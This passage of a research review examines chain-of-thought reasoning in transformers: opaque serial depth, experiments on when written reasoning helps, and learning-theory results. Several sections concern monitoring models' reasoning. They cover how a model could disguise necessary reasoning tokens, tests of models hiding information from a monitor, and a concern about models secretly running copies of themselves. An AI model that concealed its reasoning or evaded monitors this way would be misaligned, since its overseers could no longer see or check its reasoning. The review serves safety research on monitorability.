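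Architecture makes a far larger difference. An ordinary transformer with L layers, vectors of D numbers and T tokens has opaque serial depth O(L(log T + log D)). With continuous thoughts, as in Coconut, the depth grows in proportion to the number of thoughts. A recurrent network, which passes a hidden vector from each token to the next, has depth O((L + T) log D). If a model keeps a memory of unreadable vectors between conversations, its depth has no bound in terms of L, T and D.

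### What counts as readable

The measure depends on which points count as interpretable, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that this takes judgement. They suggest testing whether a reader can answer questions about the model's reasoning from those points alone, and whether training pushed the model to make those points resemble human text.

*An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) sets stricter rules based on training, so developers can apply them before they train a model. Tokens count as a readable bottleneck if the model learned in pretraining to produce human-understandable material there, it uses no new symbols without a human meaning, and nobody has retrained it to treat the tokens as a code for some other kind of data, such as its own hidden vectors. Ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't disqualify them, even if it makes the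 text illegible.

They also changed the gates, allowing each one to compute any function of two 32-bit values, so a single gate can multiply, add and apply the next function. By their count, the 26 layers of Gemma 3 1B take at most 1,922 levels, less than half the earlier figure for the same model. Depth figures are therefore comparable only if they are counted under the same rules. Sheffield and colleagues recommend that companies with secret architectures report depth as a multiple of a public model's.

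Under their rules, no open model that reasons in text has a depth above 17,000. Looping a whole model k times multiplies its depth by k, and latent reasoning multiplies it by the number of latent steps, so nine latent steps of a model as small as Gemma 3 1B would exceed 17,000.

One kind of looped model removes the limit more thoroughly. Normally each layer reads the vectors that earlier positions had at the same depth. If the loops share one store of vectors, an early loop at a new position can read what the last loop produced at the previous position. The depth of the computation then grows with every token, so the model could run a long serial computation even if it output only dots.

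Sheffield and colleagues note that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is substantially harder to monitor than that of earlier OpenAI models, and that some reports describe a looped architecture. OpenAI's chief scientist put the depth of its current models within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Sheffield and colleagues think a two- or threefold increase in depth over OpenAI's previous models is possible. They say it is unclear why the reasoning became harder to monitor, since training could also have changed how the model writes.

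### A necessary chain of thought that nobody can read

The chain of thought in Theorem 3.3 challenges the argument that necessary reasoning must be visible. On the input 1, 0, the XOR model writes 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1. Without the position table, a reader can't tell which gate each token belongs to or what the circuit computes.

Even knowing most of the table isn't enough. Suppose the last gate were the AND of nodes 1 and 6 instead of nodes 4 and 8. The model would then compute whether the first bit is 1 and the second is 0, which is a different function from XOR. On the input 1, 0 it would still write the same seven tokens. On the input 0, 1, XOR gives 1 and the other function gives 0.

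The model could also disguise the values. A model that computes the parity of 1011 bit by bit normally writes 1, 1, 0, 1. Suppose it instead flips the second and third tokens, which are marked in its position table, and undoes each flip when it reads the token back. This takes only one more term in the feed-forward part. The model then writes 1, 0, 1, 1, which looks like a copy of the input, and still gives the right answer. The same disguise works for any circuit, since a gate with flipped inputs or a flipped output is still a function of two bits.

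These tokens have to carry information, because the next step depends on them. The theorem doesn't cover whether a person can interpret that information. Under Sheffield and colleagues' rules, how a string of gate values counts toward opaque depth depends on how the network came to write it. If a network were built or trained from scratch to write such strings, every step would add to its opaque depth, because the network has no grounding in human text. If a pretrained language model drifted into writing the same strings during ordinary training, its opaque depth would stay low. Sheffield and colleagues chose to accept this because nobody can know before training how legible the text will be.

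Whether real chains of thought are readable is therefore an empirical question, and the main reason to expect them to be is that models are pretrained on human text. One test is to paraphrase the reasoning, which would destroy a string of gate values but should do little harm if the ordinary meaning of the words carries the information. Sheffield and colleagues describe an experiment on Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in which a base model performed about as well after fine-tuning on paraphrases of the trained model's reasoning as after fine-tuning on the reasoning itself. In other work, rewording a model's reasoning moderately reduced accuracy, partly because it removed words that express doubt.

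Another test gives a model a task it can do only with CoT and asks it to hide something from a monitor. Brown-Cohen and colleagues report that models struggled to hide it while performing the task well. They still expect that fine-tuning a model to conceal its reasoning would eventually succeed, since transformers can in principle hide computation in ordinary-looking text.

Whether a transformer needs CoT also depends on its depth and the task. A constant-depth transformer needs CoT to compose permutations on long enough inputs, assuming that TC0 is smaller than NC1. But composing them in pairs takes only one more round each time the number of permutations doubles. If a round takes two layers, 40 layers are enough in principle to compose about a million permutations in a single pass. Opus 4.5 answered nearly half of Greenblatt's questions with no visible reasoning.

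Planning is a better candidate for a task that forces reasoning into the text. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite a 1987 theorem that a standard form of planning under uncertainty is as hard as any problem in P, so this kind of planning probably has no fast parallel method. Sheffield and colleagues suspect that some of the actions they worry about most, such as a model secretly running copies of itself inside a company, also require long serial reasoning, but no theorem establishes this. They add that models could do some harmful things without such reasoning.

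Even when a task forces a model to write, the text need not contain an explanation. A model composing permutations of five elements only has to write down the composition so far, which is one of 120 possibilities. A planner could compare many options in parallel within one pass and write down only the one it chose. Brown-Cohen and colleagues similarly describe an interpretable token as a snapshot of the computation. Today's models often write out their reasons, which they learned to do by imitating people, but low opaque depth doesn't require this.

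## Do trained transformers gain from chain of thought as the theorem predicts?

Theorem 3.3 shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them. Together with the limits on a single pass, it suggests that on long inputs to inherently serial problems, shallow transformers that must answer at once should fail, while equally shallow ones that write down intermediate results and read them back can succeed. Li and colleagues tested this by training small transformers on four tasks.

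### Four tasks and three kinds of training

- Modular addition: add up a list of numbers and give the remainder after dividing by p. With p = 7 and the input 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, the running sums are 1, 3, 6, 3, 1, 0, so the answer is 0. With p = 2, the task is parity.
- Composition in S₅: compose a list of permutations of five objects. For (3 1 2 4 5), (1 2 3 5 4), (2 1 4 3 5), the partial compositions are (3 1 2 4 5), (3 1 2 5 4) and (1 3 5 2 4).
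- Iterated squaring: square a number r repeatedly, keeping only the remainder modulo a prime p. With p = 997, r = 2 and four squarings, the results are 4, 16, 256 and 731.
- Circuit value: compute the output of a random circuit that the prompt describes gate by gate. If gate 1 is TRUE, gate 2 is FALSE, gate 3 is the AND of the two and gate 4 negates gate 3, the values are true, false, false, true.

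A log-precision transformer can do modular addition in a single pass, but the other three tasks probably need serial computation. For S₅ and circuit value, this claim depends on the class separations discussed earlier. For iterated squaring, it depends on a conjecture used in cryptography that n squarings modulo a suitable large number take about n steps, no matter how many processors work on them.

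Each task had three training conditions. In "base", the model learned only from the final answer. In "cot", the running results followed the question, and the model learned to predict each one from the question and the correct results before it. In "hint", the model had to output the same running results at the input positions. For the sum above, that meant 1 at the first number, 3 at the second and 6 at the third. After each output, it received the next input number instead of the result it had just computed.

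Hint training separates the effect of the extra labels from the effect of the model reading back its earlier results. A 20-step chain of thought provides 20 labels per example, compared with one for the answer alone.

Li and colleagues used nanoGPT, a small public implementation of GPT, with width 512, 8 attention heads and 16-bit floating-point numbers (float16). They varied the number of layers and trained a separate model for each input length, which matches the non-uniform definition in the theory. Each model trained for a million steps on 64 new random examples per step, so it could not do well by memorising a fixed training set.

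### What the small transformers learned

| Task | Can a single pass solve it, in theory? | Trained without CoT | Trained with CoT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modular addition | Yes, at log precision | Shallow models with hints do well at moderate lengths; one layer is enough for parity | Much better on long inputs |
| Composition in S₅ | Not if TC0 is smaller than NC1 | About 20% in most settings, which is chance | Solved well |
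| Iterated squaring | Conjectured not, for large moduli | Far behind CoT at small depth | Solved, even with one layer |
| Circuit value | Not if TC0 circuits cannot solve all of P | Far behind CoT at small depth | Solved above a small depth |

On the three serial tasks, models without CoT either needed many layers or failed at every depth. Models with CoT succeeded once they had more than a few layers. Hint training always beat answer-only training, so the extra labels helped, but CoT beat both on all three tasks.

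The 20% accuracy on S₅ is the chance of guessing a number from 1 to 5. It must therefore be measured per entry of the answer, because a guess at the whole permutation would be right only 1 time in 120.

Li and colleagues scored CoT by giving the model the correct earlier tokens, instead of letting it write its own chain, and measuring how often it predicted every token correctly. With greedy decoding, a model that passes this test would write the same chain unaided, since each of its own tokens would equal the one supplied. It might also reach the right answer through a faulty chain, so the score can understate its real accuracy but not overstate it.

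The experiments match the theorems less closely than the table suggests. The theorem allows constant precision and a width that grows with log n, while these models had a fixed width of 512 and used float16 numbers, which behave like log-precision numbers at the lengths tested. The experiments therefore test the prediction about TC0, not the AC0 bound, and a one-layer model did learn parity at those lengths.

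Failure in training also doesn't prove that no suitable weights exist. Iterated squaring is the clearest case. For a given number of squarings, the answer depends only on the prime and the starting number. Both were below 1,000, so there were only about 168,000 possible pairs. A wide enough network could store all those answers in a table, so the failure without CoT on this task is a failure to learn. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their version of the task doesn't meet the technical conditions of the conjecture.

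The hint condition also has a weakness, because it matches the number of labels but not their difficulty. With CoT, each label is a simple function of a few tokens, such as the last running sum and the next number. With hints, the model has to compute each running sum from scratch in a single pass. Some of the gap between the two conditions may therefore come from CoT splitting a hard learning problem into many easy ones.

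### Arithmetic, equations and dynamic programming

Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, reached a similar conclusion at about the same time with different assumptions. They let precision grow like log n and kept depth, width and the number of heads constant. Their first two tasks are evaluating an arithmetic expression and solving a system of linear equations, both modulo a prime.

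If TC0 is smaller than NC1, no log-precision transformer with a fixed number of layers and polynomial width can do either task directly at every input size. For arithmetic, this is because expressions can encode any Boolean formula, and evaluating Boolean formulas is among the hardest problems in NC1. Multiplying two bits gives their AND, and subtracting a bit from 1 gives its NOT.

With CoT, constant-size models can do both. For arithmetic, five layers with five heads each are enough. The model performs one operation at a time and copies out the rest of the expression. Modulo 7, it would write:

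(2 + 3) × 4 − 1 = 5 × 4 − 1 = 6 − 1 = 5

For equations, four layers with five heads suffice, and the model writes out Gaussian elimination, which removes one variable at a time. These chains are long, on the order of k² tokens for an expression with k operators and m³ for a system with m variables. But they are ordinary mathematics that a person can follow, unlike a string of gate values.

The third result covers dynamic programming, which solves a problem by filling in a table of answers to smaller problems. Edit distance, for example, is the lowest cost of turning one string into another by inserting, deleting and replacing letters. Each table entry gives the cost for the first j letters of one string and the first k of the other, and it depends on only three neighbouring entries and two letters. For two strings of 20 letters, the table has 21 × 21 = 441 entries.

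Feng and colleagues proved that a constant-size transformer can fill in such a table one entry per step if small networks can compute the entries and the order in which to visit them. The entries correspond to gates in the circuit construction of Theorem 3.3, but that construction stores its wiring in the position table, whereas here the network calculates which entries to fetch. The proof assumes more than ordinary decoding allows, because the model feeds each output vector straight back in without turning it into a token from a fixed vocabulary.

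They also argue that transformers can't solve some dynamic programming problems without CoT. Their example is testing whether a string belongs to a context-free language, and the theorem assumes that TC0 is smaller than P. The proof relies on this test being as hard as any problem in P, which is true when the grammar is part of the input. But the theorem concerns one fixed language, and fixed context-free languages have fast parallel parsers. The conclusion still holds under the stronger assumption that TC0 is smaller than NC1, because the S₅ word problem is a context-free language.

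For their experiments, Feng and colleagues trained transformers of width 256 with four heads on a million examples per dataset and tested them on 100,000 others:

| Task | Sizes tested |
|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 4, 5 or 6 operators |
| Linear equations | 3, 4 or 5 variables |
| Longest increasing subsequence | 50, 80 or 100 numbers |
| Edit distance | Strings of 12, 16 or 20 letters on average |

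Three-layer models with CoT were almost perfect on all of these. Models with three, four or five layers that answered directly mostly stayed below 60%. More layers usually helped, but their accuracy was still poor on the longer inputs. A three-layer CoT model trained on expressions with up to 15 operators also did well on expressions with 16, 17 and 18.

This study had no hint condition, so the CoT models had the advantage of many more labels. The inputs were also far smaller than those the impossibility theorems describe. An expression with six operators needs at most six operations in a row, and the theory doesn't rule out a five-layer model learning most of these expressions. The experiments show that CoT makes such tasks far easier to learn, but the theorems don't prove this.

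### Large models: the 2024 meta-analysis

Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *To CoT or not to CoT?*, studied which tasks CoT helps with in models already trained on ordinary text. They searched 4,642 papers from three 2024 conferences and found 110 that compared CoT with direct answers, for a total of 1,218 comparisons. CoT raised accuracy by an average of 14.2 percentage points on symbolic tasks, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On all other tasks, average accuracy was 56.8% with CoT and 56.1% without.

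Their own tests of 14 models on 20 datasets showed the same pattern. Chain of thought raised accuracy by up to 66.9 percentage points on GSM8K (grade-school word problems) and 41.6 on MATH (competition problems), but barely improved it on commonsense and reading-comprehension questions. On MMLU, which has exam questions from 57 subjects, as much as 95% of the gain came from questions with an equals sign in their text or in the model's response.

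Sprague and colleagues also separated planning from execution. If Courtney says there were 48 people and has overstated the number by 20%, the plan is to divide 48 by 1.2, and the execution gives 40. They had models write the plan as a program, then got the answer in one of three ways. Answering straight from the plan recovered only a small part of the gain from chain of thought on many datasets. Working through the plan step by step recovered much more, and running the program on a computer did best.

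This is the strongest link between the theorem and the behaviour of language models. CoT helped with execution, where each operation depends on the result of the last, as in a circuit. The lack of gain on commonsense questions is weaker evidence, since nobody has shown that those questions need little serial computation. A model may also lack the relevant knowledge, which more steps would not supply.

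### Does the gain grow with the number of steps?

If CoT helps by adding serial steps, it should help more on problems that need more of them. Kurtulush (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, tested this on three open models, with 800 questions from each benchmark (164 for code). Direct answers were limited to 32 tokens (64 for MATH and 256 for code), which left little room for written reasoning except on code. The table gives accuracy without CoT, then with it.

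| Benchmark | Qwen-2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (word problems) | 23.1% → 91.1% | 13.8% → 73.6% | 39.9% → 93.8% |
| MATH (competition problems) | 16.8% → 84.3% | 4.7% → 63.3% | 31.9% → 87.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 74.1% → 78.7% | 68.8% → 71.3% | 82.0% → 84.4% |
| ARC-Challenge (science questions) | 90.5% → 90.5% | 82.2% → 85.5% | 94.5% → 95.2% |
| HumanEval (Python functions) | 74.4% → 45.7% | 51.8% → 61.0% | 62.2% → 85.4% |

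For the largest model, accuracy on GSM8K without CoT depended heavily on the number of arithmetic steps in the reference solution:

| Arithmetic steps | 1 | 2–3 | 4–6 | 7 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of problems | 48 | 444 | 294 | 14 |
| Without CoT | 54.2% | 53.8% | 18.0% | 7.1% |
| With CoT | 97.9% | 94.8% | 91.5% | 92.9% |

Accuracy with CoT barely changes as problems get longer, so the sharp drop without CoT isn't explained by longer problems being harder in general. On MATH, accuracy without CoT similarly fell from 45.5% to 15.4% as the number of equations in the problem rose, while accuracy with CoT stayed between 82% and 89%. Memorised answers don't explain the gap either, because CoT still added about 60 to 65 points for each model when Kurtulush changed the names and numbers in the word problems.

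The paper reports a similar decline for code, but the code figures imply that the 32-billion-parameter model solved about 16% of the problems without CoT, while the paper's main results give 62.2%. They therefore can't support the argument.

Kurtulush acknowledges that the link to the theorems is only an analogy. The lower bound on chains of table lookups, which motivated the study, guarantees failure for these models only on prompts of more than 10^(10^34) tokens, and the prompts here had a few hundred to a few thousand. The number of layers doesn't predict the drop either. The largest model has 64 layers, at least ten for every step of a six-step problem, yet it got only 18% of the problems with four to six steps right. Training didn't teach the model to use its layers for one arithmetic step after another.

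### When "reasoning off" doesn't mean off

Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, found that only 4 of 20 published comparisons of CoT with direct answers did anything to prevent reasoning in the direct answer. The rest asked for the answer alone, gave examples with bare answers or gave no instruction, so the model could still write out its reasoning.

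Many models reason even when asked not to. When Ariel and colleagues asked 29 open models for only the final answer, without any working, 43% of the replies to GSM8K questions ran past 16 tokens, and about 63% of those long replies contained a real reasoning step. They then forced a direct answer by writing the start of the reply themselves and stopping the model 16 tokens later. This forced answer is much closer to the single pass in the theory.

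The choice of baseline matters a great deal for Qwen4-Max, the most accurate model in the study, which they ran with its reasoning mode switched off:

| Benchmark | Gain from CoT over a requested answer | Gain from CoT over a forced answer |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 1.4 points | 6.1 points |
| MATH-500 | 2.7 points | 16.0 points |
| BIG-Bench Hard (logic and language puzzles) | 8.0 points | 16.2 points |

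CoT improves a strong model's score on competition mathematics by 16 points, but it seems to hardly help when the baseline merely asks the model to answer without reasoning, because the model still reasoned in writing on 79% of the questions. Changing the baseline also reversed which model gained more from CoT in about one in five pairs of open models. If the papers in the 2024 meta-analysis used similar baselines, it probably underestimates the average gains from CoT.

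A test with reworded requests supports the same explanation. The wording changed how often a model reasoned in its "direct" answer. In all 28 cases where this rate changed by at least 20 percentage points (13 models on GSM8K and 15 on MATH-500), accuracy rose as the model reasoned more often. Forced accuracy stayed flat.

The forced gain of 6.1 points on grade-school problems is also far below the 54 to 68 points in Kurtulush's smaller models. A stronger model seems to solve most of these problems in a few tokens. That is compatible with the theorems, which only limit what a model can do as inputs grow. But GSM8K has been public since 2021, so a recent model may also have memorized some of the answers.

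Ariel and colleagues note that users can no longer switch off reasoning in the current flagship models of three leading developers. Evaluators can get a direct answer from these models only by asking for one or forcing one. Forcing one can change the answer, because some models respond differently when someone else writes the start of their reply.

### Outside mathematics

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 compared recent models with reasoning mode on and off, or reasoning models with ordinary ones. Their results largely match the 2024 division by task type. *Post-Reasoning* (2026) summarises OptimalThinkingBench, a 2025 benchmark that sorts tasks by whether they benefit from long reasoning. Long reasoning helps with algorithms, graph problems, arithmetic, geometry, formal logic and strategic games, but helps little or not at all with simple factual questions and general knowledge.

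Results on tasks that require a model to track a changing state fit the serial account well. In *Reasoning Primitives in Hybrid and Non-Hybrid LLMs* (2026), versions of models trained to reason at length beat ordinary versions on state tracking and recall, often by large margins. The versions also differed in training, so the written steps may not explain the whole gain.

CoT helps little on questions that need very few reasoning steps, as one would expect if a single pass can do a few steps. In the study by Ariel and colleagues, the median gain from CoT was 0.7 points on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several Wikipedia passages. In *Synthetic Personalities* (2026), models predicted how individual people would answer survey questions. Reasoning changed accuracy by at most 2 points and made predictions between 3 and 21 times slower, depending on the model.

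Image classification is harder to explain. *AstroAlertBench* (2026) has models sort astronomical observations into five classes. With reasoning on, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5-397B were 7 to 12 points more accurate over 1,500 examples. Qwen3.5-35B did about equally well with and without reasoning, and the smallest model, Qwen3.5-4B, did clearly worse with it. Nothing suggests that choosing among five classes takes a long chain of dependent steps. Perhaps the larger models benefit from describing what they see before answering, but the comparison doesn't test this.

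In the theory, extra decoding steps never reduce what a transformer can compute, because some setting of the weights ignores the intermediate tokens. Losses like the one in the smallest model must therefore come from how the model learned to use those tokens, or from the prompt.

Such losses aren't rare. In *SyntaxBench* (2026), which tests operations on individual characters, Qwen3.6-27B did worse at recognising palindromes with reasoning on, while Gemma 4 31B scored about the same either way. A constant-depth circuit can check a palindrome by comparing all the mirrored pairs of letters at once, so the serial account doesn't predict a gain there. *Look Light, Think Heavy* (2026) found that CoT can also reduce accuracy on tasks that mainly require perceiving what is in an image. According to *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics* (2025), Liu and colleagues (2024) found tasks on which o1-preview,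 an early OpenAI reasoning model, did up to 36.63% worse than a model that answered directly.

The amount of reasoning also matters. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) tested models on what people in a story know and believe. Long reasoning and no reasoning succeeded on different hard questions, so neither was best overall. Prompting for brief step-by-step reasoning significantly improved the performance of models without built-in reasoning on one complex benchmark. In the theory, by contrast, a longer chain is never worse than a shorter one.

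## Does chain of thought add computing power, or make problems easier to learn?

In the expressivity account, as Kolaitis and Sengupta state it, decoders that write and reread tokens are strictly more powerful than decoders that don't. The main rival account holds that intermediate steps in the training data make a function easier to learn, even one that a single pass could compute. Wen, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *From Sparse Dependence to Sparse Attention*, argue that expressivity is not the main limit on large models. Without CoT, such models have struggled to count the r's in "strawberry", yet it seems likely that models with so many weights can express that function.

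"Easier to learn" can mean that fewer examples identify the right function, or that finding it takes less computation. The two often come apart.

### Linear models that learn any efficient computation

*Auto-Regressive Next-Token Predictors are Universal Learners* (Malach, 2023) studies a linear model that keeps almost none of the transformer's components. In the binary case, the model takes a weighted sum of all the tokens so far and writes 1 if the sum reaches a threshold and 0 otherwise. A single prediction of this kind can't compute the XOR of two bits. But each gate of a threshold circuit is also a weighted sum with a cutoff, so the model can evaluate such a circuit by writing one token per gate. Polynomial-size threshold circuits can simulate any polynomial-time algorithm, so this model can too.

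Parity needs surprisingly few tokens. Let c be the number of ones among seven bits. The model writes three tokens:

- t₁ is 1 if c ≥ 4.
- t₂ is 1 if c − 4t₁ ≥ 2.
- t₃ is 1 if c − 4t₁ − 2t₂ ≥ 1.

The model writes the binary digits of c, the number of ones in the input, and the last digit is the parity. The input 1011011 has five ones, so the model writes 1, 0, 1. Ten tokens are enough for a 1,000-bit input. The sums need about log n bits of precision, so this doesn't conflict with the limits on constant-precision models.

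If the training data include every intermediate token, learning is also easy. Each token is a labelled example for a linear classifier, which simple algorithms can train efficiently. Malach concludes that for every efficiently computable function there is a dataset of worked steps from which a linear next-token predictor learns to approximate it. Researchers believe no efficient algorithm can learn all such functions from inputs and answers alone. However, someone has to write out the steps, which usually requires already having a program for the task.

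This result weakens the claim that attention is what makes step-by-step computation possible, as does the single-neuron result of Magen and colleagues. Malach supported the result with an experiment on multiplying two four-digit numbers. After training on worked solutions, a network with 775 million weights and no attention got 96.9% of the answers exactly right. Goat, a transformer with seven billion weights tuned for arithmetic, scored the same. However, Malach's worked solutions contained more intermediate steps than Goat's, so the comparison reflects the data more than the architectures.

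The theorem also gives the linear model a new set of weights for every step, whereas a real transformer reuses the same weights throughout. With separate weights, both the model's size and the number of examples it needs grow with the length of the computation.

### What the steps are worth in examples

Joshi, Vardi and colleagues (2025), in *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought*, require the same next-token rule at every step. They fix a class of possible rules, assume one of them generated the data, and ask how many examples a learner needs to predict the final token on most new prompts. Each example contains either the prompt and the final token, or the whole chain of T tokens.

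They measure the richness of a class by its VC dimension, d. This is the largest number of inputs on which the rules in the class can produce every possible pattern of zeros and ones. Learning to predict a single token takes a number of examples proportional to d. For chains, the number depends on what the learner sees:

- With whole chains, m examples contain mT prefixes, each followed by a known token. The class can behave in at most about (mT)^d ways on these prefixes. The number of examples needed grows with the logarithm of that count, which gives about d log T.
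- With answers only, the learner doesn't know which tokens came in between. Each prompt has up to 2^T possible continuations, so the count rises to about (m·2^T)^d and the number of examples to about dT.

Some classes do need that many. Joshi and colleagues construct one with d = 10 for chains of 1,000 tokens. For any learner that sees fewer than 5,000 answers, this class contains a rule for which the learner will, with probability at least 0.8, be wrong on at least a quarter of new prompts.

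Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran (2026) later proved, in *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning*, that when the examples include the steps, the number needed does not have to grow with the chain length T. Without the steps, they found that the number can grow at almost any rate between constant and linear, such as √T, depending on the class. Li (2026), in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Learning Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought*, settled the exact rate and showed that reproducing an entire chain takes no more examples than predicting one token, up to a constant factor.

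Li's method is far too slow to use, because it builds an enormous graph for every new prompt. *Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging* (Altabaa, Lafferty and Montasser, 2026) reaches the same rate for binary tokens with a much simpler method, which trains several models on random resamples of the data and takes a majority vote on each token. A single model that fits all the training chains can still make a mistake somewhere in a long new chain, and Li showed that this can worsen the rate by a factor of log T. The vote is wrong only if at least half of the models err at the same step. For chains of 1,000 tokens and 99% confidence, 18 models are enough.

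All these results assume that some rule in the class fits the data perfectly and that each prompt has exactly one correct chain, but ordinary text satisfies neither condition.

### When the examples suffice but the search does not

For some classes of rules, training on the intermediate steps does not reduce the number of examples needed. Joshi and colleagues consider rules that simulate a Turing machine, writing one token per machine step. A machine with ten states and three tape symbols has a table of 30 entries with 60 options each, so there are 60³⁰ possible machines. The paper's general bound for finite classes implies that about 2,550 examples are enough for 90% accuracy with 99% confidence. That number is enough whether the machine runs for a thousand steps or a million, and whether or not the examples show the steps.

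When the training examples show the machine's steps, the learner can work out the machine's state and the symbol under its head at every point, see what the machine did next, and copy that into its transition table. Given only the answers, the learner has to search for a machine that produces them all, and nobody knows an efficient way to do this.

Joshi and colleagues prove a gap of this kind for linear rules that read the last d tokens and use the same weights at each step. If the examples contain the steps, linear programming finds suitable weights in polynomial time. If the examples contain only the answers, no polynomial-time method can learn to predict those answers, assuming that constant-depth threshold circuits are hard to learn. That assumption follows from standard cryptographic ones, such as that RSA encryption is hard to break.

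A rule that reads only the last d tokens has only d bits of memory. To simulate a Turing machine with a small, fixed set of weights, a model must find the head's last visit to a cell, which attention can do at any distance. Malach shows that a model doesn't need attention if every step has its own weights. Attention lets a short program run for a long time, and short programs take fewer examples to learn.

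By the same counting argument, the construction in Theorem 3.3 seems hard to learn. Its position table lists every gate, so the number of possible tables grows exponentially with the number of gates.

### Parity with hidden bits

So far, parity has meant the parity of a whole string. Most of the learning results concern a harder version, in which the answer is the parity of k particular bits and the learner doesn't know which ones. Wen and colleagues prove that a one-layer transformer with O(log n) bits of precision can compute any such function in a single pass, for k slightly smaller than n, so if such a model fails to learn one, the reason is not limited expressivity.

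The function is hard to find because a guess with even one wrong bit is no better than a random guess. The parities of any two different sets of bits agree on exactly half of all inputs, even if the sets differ in a single bit. The average gradient is therefore almost the same whichever set is correct.

Kim and Suzuki (2024), in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, turned this into a theorem about gradient-based training on final answers. If the gradients contain tiny worst-case errors, polynomially many updates can leave the model no better than chance. The result is weaker for polynomially large training sets than for exponentially large ones. The data still contain enough information to find the hidden set, since Gaussian elimination recovers it from about as many examples as there are bits.

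Intermediate steps break the search for the hidden bits into small pieces. Suppose bits 1, 2 and 4 of five are the hidden ones. On the input 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, the chain of running parities is 0, 1, 0. Among training examples whose second running parity is 1, the next token is always the opposite of bit 4, but it matches each of the other bits only half the time. The learner can therefore identify bit 4 without knowing the other hidden bits. With 15 hidden bits among 30, it needs at most 15 × 30 = 450 such comparisons, while there are about 155 million possible sets of hidden bits.

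Kim and Suzuki proved that a simplified one-layer transformer can learn the task in a single gradient update if the data contain the intermediate parities. Their proof uses teacher forcing, where the model receives the correct earlier tokens during training instead of its own. Wen and colleagues proved that a similar model needs only about n examples with CoT, ignoring logarithmic factors. Without CoT, the number of examples needed is exponential in k if training makes a constant number of passes over the data and uses less than about nk bits of memory.

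Their experiments show the same gap. With CoT, a model with one layer and one head learned every task they tried on 100-bit inputs, from 20 hidden bits up to all 100. Without CoT, it failed to learn tasks with four or more hidden bits within the limit of ten million examples.

Training repeatedly on the same examples weakens the barrier. On 20-bit inputs with six hidden bits, Wen and colleagues trained models without CoT for 1,000 passes over the same 10,000 examples, and nearly every combination of layers and heads reached perfect accuracy. With CoT, five passes were enough. A four-layer model without CoT learned from 50,000 examples but failed with a million. Kim and Suzuki's analysis suggests this is because different parities correlate slightly by chance in a small training set, which gives the gradient a signal to follow. Those correlations shrink as the set grows, so more data can make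 this problem harder.

### Joining facts that never appear together

Prystawski, Li and Goodman (2023), in *Why think step by step?*, trace the benefit of CoT to the structure of the training data. People mostly write about closely connected things, so one text may link A with B and another may link B with C, while no text links A with C.

Suppose a model is trained on text about weather and harvests, and about harvests and prices, but never about weather and prices. A drought brings a poor harvest 80% of the time. Prices are high 90% of the time after a poor harvest and 20% of the time after a good one. If weather affects prices only through the harvest, the chance of high prices after a drought is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 76%. If the model writes down the harvest before the price, it uses only relationships that appear in its training data. If it predicts the price directly, it has no example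 to learn from and may fall back on the overall frequency of high prices, which is about 32% if droughts occur in 10% of years and harvests are poor in 10% of the other years.

Prystawski and colleagues proved that such a gap exists for a simple chain of variables. They then trained language models on samples from more complex networks of linked variables, where each sample included only some of the variables. Intermediate steps improved the models' estimates only when the variables in a sample were close to each other in the network.

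Neither serial depth nor the number of examples explains this gain. A model could easily store the figure of 76% and recall it in one pass, and weather and prices would never appear together in more texts of the same kind.

### Learning from final answers alone

Developers often train reasoning models with reinforcement learning, rewarding correct final answers without supplying the steps. Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*, asked whether a model trained this way learns a step-by-step solution.

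Their task has two separate chains of n numbered points. The prompt lists the arrows of both chains in any order and then names a starting point. The model writes one point after another until it reaches the end of either chain, and it earns a reward if that chain contains the starting point. Guessing succeeds half the time. The bound of Li and colleagues implies that, if TC0 is smaller than NC1, no log-precision transformer with a fixed number of layers can answer perfectly in one step for every n. With intermediate steps, a one-layer model can follow the arrows.

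Instead of following the arrows, a model could earn the reward by wandering back and forth along the right chain for a very long time before reaching its end. Ran-Milo and colleagues proved that training still teaches the model to follow the arrows if a fixed share of the training examples start close to the end. This takes time polynomial in n, and the trained model then handles starting points at any distance. If every example starts at least some fixed fraction of n steps from the end, the model's behaviour barely changes even after training for a time exponential in n.

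Easy examples matter because they give the model fewer chances to make a wrong jump. Once an untrained model jumps to the other chain or to a distant point, it is about equally likely to finish at either end, so the reward gives no information about its earlier steps. If it makes such a jump on 10% of steps, its chance of avoiding one is 73% when it starts three steps from the end and at most 0.6% when it starts 49 steps away.

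The assumptions are strong. The model has one layer of attention without softmax, training follows exact average gradients, and some of the weights stay fixed. The theorem for the successful case also excludes examples of medium difficulty, a restriction that Ran-Milo and colleagues think is an artefact of the proof. Most importantly, the model can output only points, and before training it is already more likely to step forward than back. Training therefore strengthens an existing tendency to write useful steps.

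A test on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, an ordinary small language model, supports the role of easy examples. The model had to find the value of a variable in a system of equations, and its reward depended on the final answer and its format. Ran-Milo and colleagues tested it on problems at the hardest level, 15:

| Problems in training | Accuracy on level 15 |
|---|---|
| Level 15 only | 52.9% |
| Levels 1 to 15 | 96.2% |
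| Levels 1 to 10 | 91.6% |

Training on only very simple problems also failed to generalise to the hard ones.

### Which experiments separate the accounts?

CoT gives a model labels for the intermediate results during training, and it lets the model read those results back. Researchers have tested each of these without the other:

| | Labels for the answer only | Labels for every intermediate result |
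|---|---|---|
| Model doesn't read results back | "Base" runs of Li and colleagues: weakest | "Hint" runs of Li and colleagues: better |
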